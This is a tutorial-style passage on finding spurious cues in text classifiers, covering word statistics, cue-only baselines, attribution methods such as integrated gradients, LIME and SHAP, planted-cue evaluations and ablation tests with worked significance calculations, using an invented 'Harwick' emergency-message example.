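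A named-entity recogniser, a program that marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text, can sort the names, and a simple pattern can find numerals. Developers should still keep counts for individual words, because in a combined count a town that usually appears with the label "urgent" can cancel out another that usually does not. Numerals probably need to be split into several types as well. Area codes, prices, years and death tolls enter the data for different reasons, and combining them could have hidden the area code 650 in Spambase among the prices in the spam.

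Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, grouped words by topic instead. They asked ChatGPT twice which topics each text mentioned and kept only the texts where the two answers agreed. On restaurant reviews that people had labelled, ChatGPT matched the human labels for "service" 90.4% of the time, close to the 92.9% agreement among the human annotators. In a set of shoe reviews, the words most strongly associated with "size" included "small", "9m", "8w", "105" and "95", which a count of single words would have treated as unrelated.

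Many topics in the original datasets appeared more often with one label than another. For example, most Yelp reviews that mentioned food were positive. A small language model fine-tuned on film reviews also seemed to learn an association between music and positive reviews. Its accuracy on positive reviews, relative to negative ones, was 12 percentage points higher when the reviews mentioned music, and 2.5 points higher when they mentioned comedy. These figures compare different sets of reviews, so something else about the reviews that mention music could explain part of the gap.

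Pooling depends on choosing useful types. A developer can start with places, people, organisations, numbers, dates and stock phrases, and can prompt a language model for more patterns to test.

### Cue-only baselines

Word scores assess cues one at a time, while a cue-only baseline measures how well a set of cues predicts the label together. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure: choose which part of the input to keep, reduce every training and test example to that part, train a new model from scratch, and test it on the reduced test set. The part kept could be just the place names, the opening line of each article, or the document codes on scanned files. The new model's accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

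The method became well known in 2018 through the hypothesis-only tests of natural language inference data. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* used fastText, a classifier whose only inputs were words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly from the hypotheses alone, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% on one test set and 52.3% on another, against about 35% for the most common label.

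Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the ten-dataset comparison mentioned earlier. Their model reached 86.6% from the hypotheses alone on a dataset that other researchers generated automatically from grammatical annotations, while the best published result using both sentences was 80.6%. On four other datasets, it did no better than always guessing the most common label. They also counted how many sentences contain at least one word whose P(*y* | *w*) exceeds a chosen level. This count shows how much of a dataset the predictive words cover, which a list of the most predictive words does not.

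Very few words may be enough to predict the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* trained simple classifiers on between one and 50 words chosen by a chi-squared test, another measure of association. Hypotheses written by language models were much easier to classify this way than those written by crowd workers. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. A hypothesis-only model trained on the crowd workers' data scored 72% on that data and 88% on GPT-4's, so the two datasets shared many cues, and GPT-4 used them more consistently.

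A baseline's training data also affects which cues it can find. *IndoNLI* (2021), which introduced an Indonesian inference dataset, compared test examples by lay writers with examples by experts. Its hypothesis-only model reached about 60% on the lay set. Negations made up all of the top three words by PMI for one of the labels in the lay set, but only one of the top three in the expert set. However, the training data contained no expert examples, so the paper acknowledges that those could have their own cues, which its models could not have learned.

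#### What the cue statistics of one word can explain

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined a task in which a model is given a claim and a reason and must choose which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people.

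To measure how much a single cue could contribute, they defined three quantities. A cue's applicability is the number of examples in which only one of the two assumptions contains it. Its productivity is the share of those examples in which that assumption is correct, and its coverage is its applicability divided by the total number of examples. For "not", productivity was 61% and coverage was 64%. Choosing the assumption with "not", and guessing when the cue does not apply, would therefore be right about 57% of the time (0.61 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36). The productivity of "not" was 65% in the training data but only 52% in the test data, so this word explains little of BERT's test score.

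A BERT model that saw only the two assumptions reached 71% in its best run. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao added both gains to the 71% to account for all of BERT's 77%. That calculation is weak because these scores are the best of 20 runs, and the median fell when either part was added. In a more convincing test, they negated each claim, which makes the other assumption correct, and combined the new examples with the originals so that every cue appeared equally often in correct and incorrect assumptions. BERT's best score was then 53%.

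#### How to read a high or low score

Cue-only baselines still reveal problems in new benchmarks. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied tests in which a language model must find the step where an AI agent went wrong. In one set of 311 runs, a logistic regression that scored each step using only that step's words found the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it 58.8% of the time. Some of the classifier's largest weights were on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". Deleting the phrases that recurred across faulty steps lowered its accuracy only to 98.4%.

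Even a perfect baseline score doesn't show whether another model uses the same cue. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, which gave every judge a second cue to the label. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the scores of judges they had fine-tuned on the benchmark fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not trained on the benchmark's labels, fell by at most nine.

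A model and a baseline can also get the same score by being right on different examples. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the current step each got 82 of 163 cases right, but only 36 were the same cases. Developers should therefore report a model's accuracy on the examples the baseline gets wrong. One inference model in the 2018 study scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The drop is consistent with reliance on cues, but the examples the classifier got wrong could also be harder for other reasons.

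A low baseline score does not prove that a dataset is free of spurious cues. Feng and colleagues built an inference dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The pair revealed the label, but neither word predicted it alone, so a baseline given only one sentence could do no better than chance. They found a natural example in SNLI, where a hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the examples it had got wrong. One of those nouns was "camera". People in the photo captions tend to smile at cameras, so the word helps predict that "The young boy is crying" is a contradiction. A place name and a date could work together in the same way.

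Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, turned the comparison into a measure of how much a full text adds to a chosen set of shortcuts. They trained one classifier on features such as the proportion of punctuation marks and another on the whole text, then subtracted the second classifier's average cross-entropy loss from the first's. By this measure, the full text added about 0.4 nats more information in MultiNLI than in a dataset of paired questions (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Part of that difference may reflect MultiNLI's three labels, which allow a maximum of 1.10 nats, compared with 0.69 for two labels. The measure also counts any shortcut left out of the chosen set as genuine information about the task.

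### Deciding which predictive words are spurious

The scores and baselines don't distinguish a place name like "Harwick" from a relevant word like "trapped". Gardner and colleagues argue that tasks meant to test language understanding don't need this distinction, because in those tasks every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader judges the whole review. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single word, so that only combinations of words carry information about the label.

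This standard is reasonable for a benchmark that tests understanding, but strange for a working classifier. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps to classify film reviews accurately. A developer who applied their standard to emergency messages would have to be as suspicious of "trapped" as of "Harwick".

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with an artificial example in which every sentence names a food and gives an opinion of it, as in "the pizza was amazing". Each sentence has two labels, the sentiment and the food. If 90% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 90% of those about sushi are negative, "pizza" predicts a positive label, even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment. The same replacement would change the correct food label, so whether a word matters depends on which label is being predicted.

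Eisenstein also showed that a word can matter without predicting anything by itself. Suppose half the positive sentences say that a dish "was delicious" and half that it "wasn't disappointing", and the negative ones are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Neither the adjective nor the negation predicts the sentiment alone, but changing either one reverses it. This perfect balance is very unlikely in real data, so nearly every word will correlate with the label to some degree. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a word to be a spurious cue in the causal sense, and that identifying spurious cues takes knowledge of the task.

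*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the usual causal explanation, which starts with a third factor, such as a flood in Harwick, that is informative about both the words and the label.

#### Words that are needed but not enough

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) use two probabilities to divide the words that researchers call spurious into two groups. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another that fits the context would change the text's correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would change that label to the one the word predicts.

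A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency. "Not" in an inference hypothesis has high necessity but low sufficiency, which explains why it was harder to classify than "george". Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus sufficiency, so they call both the name and "not" spurious. They admit that, read strictly, this definition makes almost every word spurious, because context can change any word's effect. Under the definition used here, only the director's name is a spurious cue.

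A good model's prediction should stay the same when somebody replaces "Spielberg", but often should change when somebody deletes "not". To test whether a model relies too much on "not", a tester has to keep the word and change its surroundings, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues saw this with another necessary cue, the overlap in words between premise and hypothesis. On sentence pairs with high overlap where the hypothesis does not follow, the same model scored 56.2% on one test set and 93.6% on another. The first set also required understanding constructions that were rare in the training data, so its lower score does not measure reliance on overlap alone.

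To test necessity for "Harwick", a developer could take a sample of the urgent messages, replace "Harwick" with the name of another town, and ask people who do not know the original labels to label the edited messages. If almost no labels change, necessity is low. Inserting "Harwick" into harmless messages would test sufficiency. Both tests measure what the correct label depends on and do not involve a trained model.

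Place names are sometimes relevant to the correct label. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "He lives in the northern part of Canada" and the hypothesis "He stays in a cold place". Replacing "Canada" with "Egypt" would change the answer, so the name is relevant. In the toxicity data that Chew and colleagues studied, by contrast, "Canada" was a spurious cue. Whether "Harwick" is spurious can also depend on the task. If "urgent" means that somebody's life is in danger, the town's name should not matter. If it means that the northern depot must send a crew, and Harwick is in that depot's area, the classifier should use the name. A list of place names to remove should therefore be specific to a task and to a written definition of its labels.

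#### Using matched sentences to sort the list

Judging every flagged word by hand takes time, so Wang and Culotta (2020) tried to automate part of the process in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. For each sentence containing a flagged word, their method finds the sentence without that word whose surrounding text is most similar. It uses BERT's representations to compare up to five words on each side. If the sentences in these pairs usually have different labels, the word probably affects the label.

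For example, the method paired "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive review, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. It paired "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin", and both were positive. With labels of +1 and −1, the estimated effect of a word is the average difference over its *N* sentences:

effect = (1 / *N*) × sum of (label of the sentence − label of its match)

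The first pair contributes 2 and the second contributes 0. Good matches are often unavailable, so Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to sort words into spurious and genuine, using the estimated effect along with the closeness of the matches and the word's weight in an initial model. Two people labelled the words for training and testing, and agreed on 96% of them.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a randomly chosen genuine word. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

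| Dataset | Trained on words from the same dataset | Trained on words from a related dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets (toxicity) | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are good enough for choosing which words a person should check first, but too low for deleting words automatically. An AUC of 0.657 means that about a third of such pairs are ranked in the wrong order. Wang and Culotta attribute many of the errors to genuine words that appeared too rarely to have good matches, and most town names would have the same problem. Matching whole types of names might help, but Wang and Culotta did not test this.

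They also removed words from the original classifiers in order of how spurious the words seemed. For film and Kindle reviews, this improved AUC by up to 20% and 30% respectively on sentences where the spurious word pointed to the wrong label, but reduced it by about 20% on the more common sentences where the word pointed to the right one. Overall performance therefore gradually declined, and a developer who looked only at the overall score would have kept the words.

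## Finding which words the trained model uses

Screening the training data identifies words that a model could use. Attribution scores each word in a text by how much it contributed to the trained model's prediction.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. Its accuracy was 94.0% on posts held back from training. When they examined a single prediction, the words with the highest scores included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. Training without many of these words lowered accuracy on the held-back posts to 88.6% but raised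 it on the web pages to 69.0%.

### How the methods score a word

A developer can read the weights of a logistic regression, but in a neural network a word's effect depends on the words around it. Attribution methods therefore give each word a separate score in each text.

The fastest methods use the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes with small changes in the input. A word's embedding is a list of numbers, and the gradient has one number for each of them. One way to score the word is to take the gradient's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Another, called gradient × input, multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products.

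A gradient can miss a word that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting *x* to 0 would reduce the output to 0. A classifier that is already almost certain of its answer may be on a similar flat stretch. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline *x*′, such as a text whose embeddings are all zero, to the real input *x*:

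score of input *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. With several inputs, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline.

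LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many copies of a text with random words removed, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a small linear model that predicts the output from the remaining words. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each word's score is its weight in the linear model.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores words using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A word's score is the average change in the model's output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the text's words one at a time. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only this rule meets three conditions, including that the scores add up to the prediction and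 that a word's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the word contributes more. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the words, over a million for a 20-word message, so practical versions use samples or approximations.

Suppose a classifier gives a message a 0.9 probability of being urgent if it contains "Harwick", "trapped" or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. In a message with both words, deleting just one leaves the probability at 0.9. SHAP averages what each word adds over both orders in which the words can be added. The first word adds 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each scores 0.4. LIME also gives each word 0.4 if all four versions of the message count equally. If the version with neither word counts a quarter as much as the others, both scores fall to about 0.23. Because the same classifier can produce different scores, a score is hard to interpret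 without knowing the method and settings used.

Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree too. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with the value 1, while SHAP divides it equally. They write that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

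Scoring every word in a long text takes a lot of computation and misses meaning that spans several words, as Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CafGa*. Their tool lets users choose how to group the words before scoring them, so a developer could give "featured image" or a whole dateline a single score.

### From single predictions to a habit

A high score in one text does not show that the model treats the word the same way in others, so a developer looking for a consistent pattern has to combine scores from many texts. Averaging a word's scores over the texts that contain it favours rare words, much as PMI does, while adding them up favours common ones. Ribeiro and colleagues add up the absolute scores and take the square root. They then pick a few texts that together contain as many of the important words as possible, so that a reviewer with little time sees a varied sample.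 When people with no training in machine learning compared explanations of the two newsgroup classifiers, they were good at identifying the one that did better on web pages, even though the other was more accurate on the held-back posts.

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, grouped texts by the words that mattered most to the model. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and scored every token by the L2 norm of its gradient. They then took 2,500 reviews that the model had classified as negative, reduced each to its five highest-scoring tokens, and sorted them into five groups with a standard clustering algorithm. Four of the groups had top words such as "terrible", "worst" and "boring", while the top tokens of the fifth were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2".

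The numbers in the numeric group came from ratings such as "4 / 10" and "3 out of 10". A pattern search found such ratings in at least 12% of all IMDB reviews and in 245 (9.8%) of the 2,500 clustered reviews. Of the reviews in the numeric group, 98% contained a rating (its precision), and the group included 50% of all the reviews with ratings (its recall). When Ebert and colleagues clustered the same reviews by PMI instead, the best group had a precision of 12% and a recall of 19%, which is hardly better than a random selection. Clustering by PMI failed to find the pattern because a token such as "3" appears in both positive and negative reviews, so its counts in the two classes are not very different.

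Most of the reviews with ratings that the numeric group missed had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens. Either the model relied less on the rating in those reviews, or the gradient scores failed to show its reliance. The model used ratings the same way in positive reviews, with high numbers in place of low ones. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) notes that "7 out of 10" can be enough for a positive prediction even when the rest of the review is rewritten to be negative. A rating does not fit the definition of a spurious cue well, because it expresses the reviewer's opinion, but the problem is that the model ignores the rest of the review.

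Another group, in a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, consisted of harmless comments that all began with "redirect talk:" followed by a title. Software had generated them, and they made up more than 1% of the test set. PMI did not link "redirect" or "talk" on its own to the harmless label.

Ebert and colleagues also checked whether the model responded to the words with the highest combined scores. Inserting one of the top ten words for toxicity into a harmless comment raised the predicted probability of toxicity by an average of 41 percentage points, compared with 31 for the top words by PMI. Masking these words in toxic comments lowered the probability by 34 points for the combined score and 22 for PMI. These results support using the method to find words the model uses, whether or not they are spurious. The method ignores word order, so it cannot find a rule that depends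 on where a word appears.

### Comparing attributions across datasets

An attribution list mixes genuine and spurious words. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to separate them by comparing datasets. They illustrate the problem with a classifier that labels a disappointed review positive because it mentions Spielberg, and a favourable sentence negative because it contains the words "New York Subway".

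The first step scores words by BERT's attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the text. It averages each word's scores over the dataset and subtracts a penalty for rarity, which is about ten times as large for a word seen once as for a word seen 1,000 times. The second step runs the same model on another dataset for the same task and looks for words that are important in the first dataset but not in the second. For example, "great" should matter in both film and restaurant reviews, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews.

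This assumes that genuine words stay important from one dataset to another and that spurious ones do not. The assumption fails for "delicious", which is genuine but rarely appears outside food reviews. It would also fail for a spurious cue that predicts the label in both datasets, since the subtraction would remove it from the list. Town names are particularly difficult because one such as "Harwick" would probably be missing from a second set of emergency messages, so it would look spurious even if the label depended on which depot had to send a crew.

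The third step deals with words like "delicious" by replacing each remaining word with similar ones and keeping it on the list only if the model's accuracy changes enough. In one review, changing "iPhone" to "ipod" changed the prediction from positive to negative. This step is consistent with Chew and colleagues' experiment, in which fine-tuning changed how the model represented "movie" but barely affected "film".

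Three human judges then decided whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. The table shows the share they considered spurious.

| Dataset | After scoring | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen product reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing datasets made little difference for film reviews, and the judges still considered two-thirds of the words on the final list genuine. The method worked best on kitchen products, where it found brand names such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". In restaurant reviews it found words such as "patio", "burgers" and "bartenders". Wang and colleagues also tried it on a classifier that distinguishes surgeons from other physicians, using biographies selected so that gender helped predict occupation. Six of the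 top ten words were gendered, such as "she" and "ms.".

### Checking the methods with a planted cue

All these results depend on the scores being right, which is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which words a real model uses. Different methods can rank the same word at opposite extremes. In one film review, the gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, gradient × input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle.

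Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, which Filippova and Ebert summarise in an article of the same name. They invented tokens that appeared nowhere in the original data, inserted them into copies of some texts, and labelled those copies by a rule about the tokens, so they knew which words determined the labels. They then trained one model on the original data plus the altered copies and another on the original data alone.

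Before testing any attribution method, they checked that the first model had learned the rule. It had to score close to 100% on new texts labelled by the rule, while the second model had to score no better than chance. Both conditions held, so the first model must have used the planted tokens to classify those texts. A good attribution method should therefore rank those tokens first.

They tested three kinds of rule:

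- **Single token:** the presence of one token sets the label.
- **Token in context:** a token sets the label only if a second token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two tokens set the label according to which comes first.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked in the top one for the first rule and the top two for the others. The texts are short film reviews. The LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes a text word by word.

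| Method | BERT: single / context / ordered | LSTM: single / context / ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 |

The gradient norm, the simplest of the four methods, was almost perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half the tokens in the two-token rules. Gradient × input worked well for the LSTM but poorly for BERT. All four methods would have seemed reliable if tested only on the LSTM with the single-token rule.

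Small changes to a method also affected its results. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking their norm reduced the single-token result from 0.99 to about 0.4. For integrated gradients on the ordered pair, changing the baseline from a mask token to a padding token reduced the result from 0.71 to 0.14. LIME needed about 1,000 altered copies of each text to work well, especially on longer texts. Results were generally worse on long reviews.

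These rules were easier to find than most real cues because they were always right and used tokens with no other meaning. A method that fails here is unlikely to do better on a place name that predicts the label 80% of the time, but success on planted tokens does not guarantee success on real ones. The errors also matter for repair methods that train a model to give known spurious words low scores, because unreliable scores are a poor guide for training, as Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*.

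### Cues that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who does not know which cue to look for. They tested only image models, which classified X-rays and dog breeds, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class.

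When an image contained the tag, attribution maps from a model that relied on the tag highlighted it. A reviewer who looked only at images without the tag got little warning from the maps. Maps from a model that did not rely on the tag also tended to highlight it, which led to false alarms. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a model. When the model relied on a planted signal, participants who had not been warned about the signal gave a median rating of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Only one method led even the warned participants to reject the models, with a median rating of 2. It measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user must name beforehand.

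The results may not carry over fully to text. A list of words is easier to read than a heat map, and Ebert and colleagues' clusters revealed the numeric ratings without anyone naming them first. But a reviewer of text explanations would face the same problem if the sample contained no messages from Harwick. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 reply to Adebayo and colleagues, proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may work for unknown signals.

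Another approach is to look for predictions with unusual attributions. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) applies this to classifiers that take both an image and a text. Planting a line beginning "Site:" raised the text's share of the attribution from 41.2% to 72.9%. Checking for such departures from the model's usual pattern caught 73.8% of the cases with a planted text cue and flagged none of the clean inputs tested. A looser threshold caught 81.0% but flagged 4.4% of the clean inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in another. Nobody has to guess the cue in advance, but the check would probably miss a cue like the Reuters dateline, which is so common in ISOT that relying on it would be part of the model's usual pattern.

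### Tracing a name through the model

The methods so far relate a model's output to its input, while Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, examined the model's internal computation between the two. They trained GPT-2 on short extracts from IMDB reviews, after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. About 0.3% of the training reviews contained one of these names.

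That was enough to make the model depend strongly on the actors' names. It labelled 84.1% of positive reviews correctly with their original names, but 54.3% when the "negative" actor's name replaced them. For negative reviews, substituting the "positive" actor's name reduced accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%. When planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model mislabelled nearly every review in which the actor's name didn't match the sentiment.

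Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a neutral name of the same length. To find the components responsible, they copied the activity of one component at a time from one run into the other and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two labels. Most of the direct effect came from a few attention heads in the last layers, especially one in the final layer. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the position where the model is working. Earlier layers retrieved information associated with the name, and the heads in the last layers, called "label heads", passed it on as evidence for one label.

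GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so what it stores at the position of a name cannot reflect the words after it. The label heads were therefore using information from the name that did not take the rest of the review into account. Copying only this pathway from a run with the "negative" actor into a run with a neutral name reproduced more than half of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews, and other parts of the model must account for the rest.

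Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution. For each label head, it multiplies the attention the head gives a token by how strongly the information from that token favours one label over the other. It then adds the results for all the heads. The method runs the model only once per text, while LIME ran it on 3,000 altered copies.

On reviews with planted and neutral names, the new method and LIME ranked planted names higher about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. The new method left a wider gap between the scores of planted and neutral names, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. Its scores can mislead in other cases, because a model may store its conclusion about a whole sentence at the final full stop, and the method would then attribute the conclusion to the full stop.

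With the label heads switched off, mismatched actors' names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points, down from 30, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. This is stronger evidence of reliance than a score, because it comes from changing the model and measuring the result. But accuracy on negative reviews with the "positive" actor still fell by about 11 points. The experiments also covered only actors' names in one small model, and in other models later heads might compensate for the ones switched off.

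### Turning scores into suspects

Before relying on an attribution method, a developer can repeat Bastings and colleagues' test by planting a cue in a copy of the training data and training the same kind of model on that copy. The method that finds the planted cue most reliably is a reasonable choice for the real model. The developer should run it on texts with every label and from every source, including some that contain each word the data screen flagged, and record which label each word favours and in which texts it gets its highest attribution scores.

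Words that appear on both lists are the first ones to test. If only the data screen found a word, it should stay on the list, because attribution may have missed it or the model may be using it together with other cues. A word that only attribution found may belong to a pattern that word counts miss, as the digits in the film ratings did. The score is a reason to suspect a word, and the next step is to change the word and measure how the prediction changes.

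## Ablation tests: deleting, masking and swapping words

An ablation test removes or replaces a suspected word in each text that contains it, then compares the trained model's output on the original and edited versions. If nothing else in the text changes, any difference in the output comes from the edit. It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from losing that particular word and how much would follow from any edit.

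### Four edits and a control

The developer first selects the test texts that contain the cue. These should include texts with every label, because a cue does most of its harm in the conflict cases. The developer then makes several edited versions of each text. The table shows these versions for an invented message, "Two people trapped on a roof in Harwick since Tuesday".

| Edit | Edited message | What a change in the output measures |
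|---|---|---|
| Delete | Two people trapped on a roof in since Tuesday | Losing the name, plus the broken grammar |
| Mask | Two people trapped on a roof in (mask token) since Tuesday | Losing the name, with a placeholder left in its position |
| Type marker | Two people trapped on a roof in LOCATION since Tuesday | Losing this name, while the message still names some place |
| Swap | Two people trapped on a roof in Tarnley since Tuesday | Having this name instead of another town's |
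| Control swap | Two people trapped on a roof in Harwick since Thursday | Editing a word that nobody suspects |

A swap keeps the sentence natural and tests whether the model reacts to Harwick in particular. The new name should appear about equally often with each label in the data screen. If the developer swaps Harwick for another town that flooded, the model may react to both names in the same way. Averaging over several replacement names makes the result depend less on any one name.

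Swapping one place name for another cannot detect a rule about place names in general. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to treat any country as a sign of excitement. Replacing Peru with Kenya would probably have changed little, even though the model relied heavily on the place names. A type marker has a similar limitation because it still indicates that the message names a place. Deleting the whole phrase "in Harwick" removes that information and leaves a grammatical sentence. If the deletion changes the output much more than the swap does, the model is probably responding to the mention of a place as well as to the specific name.

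Type markers may also be words the model has never seen. This matters less if the developers used the same markers in training. Seeberger and Riedhammer (2022), in *Enhancing Crisis-Related Tweet Classification with Entity-Masked Language Modeling and Multi-Task Learning*, found that training with markers helps with new events.

The control word should be about as common as the suspected word, break into a similar number of tokens and appear in a similar position. It also must not be a suspected cue itself. A weekday might work for emergency messages, but it would be a poor control in ISOT, where weekday names are signs of a Reuters article.

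A single control word may be unusual, so it is safer to use many. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used many when they tested whether the words an attribution method highlights matter to a model. They kept the highlighted fifth of a text, deleted or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They did the same with 50 random sets of the same number of words. In 18 of 56 comparisons that used deletion on English text, the highlighted words beat fewer than half of the random sets. The drop in confidence alone would not have revealed this, because removing almost any words makes a model's output worse.

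The same comparison works for a place name. The developer deletes the name, then deletes other words from the same texts at random, and counts how often a random deletion has at least as large an effect:

*p* = (1 + number of random edits with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random edits)

With 50 random edits, the smallest possible *p* is 1/51, or about 0.02. A developer who tests dozens of cues at once needs more random edits, because a *p* of 0.02 would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

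### Measuring the change

Suppose that 400 test messages name a place. Swapping the names lowers the mean probability of "urgent" from 0.78 to 0.61, while swapping a matched control word in the same messages lowers it only to 0.75. The effect of the name is the first drop minus the second:

(0.78 − 0.61) − (0.78 − 0.75) = 0.14

This calculation assumes that, apart from the effect of the name's meaning, the control edit disturbs the model about as much as the name edit does.

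The developer calculates the same difference for each message to see how precise the figure is. If those 400 differences have a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error of their mean is 0.35 / √400 = 0.0175, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.17. Comparing each message with itself removes the variation between messages, which would otherwise widen the interval.

The flip rate is the share of messages whose predicted label changes. Here it is 72 of 400, or 18%. Of the 72, 62 go from "urgent" to "not urgent" and 10 go the other way. If the swap had no systematic effect, we would expect the two numbers to be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far they are from equal:

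(62 − 10)² / (62 + 10) = 37.6

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so 37.6 is very strong evidence that the swap pushes predictions away from "urgent". The formula does not use the 328 unchanged predictions. Repeating the test with the control versions in place of the originals checks whether the shift comes from the swap itself or would follow any edit.

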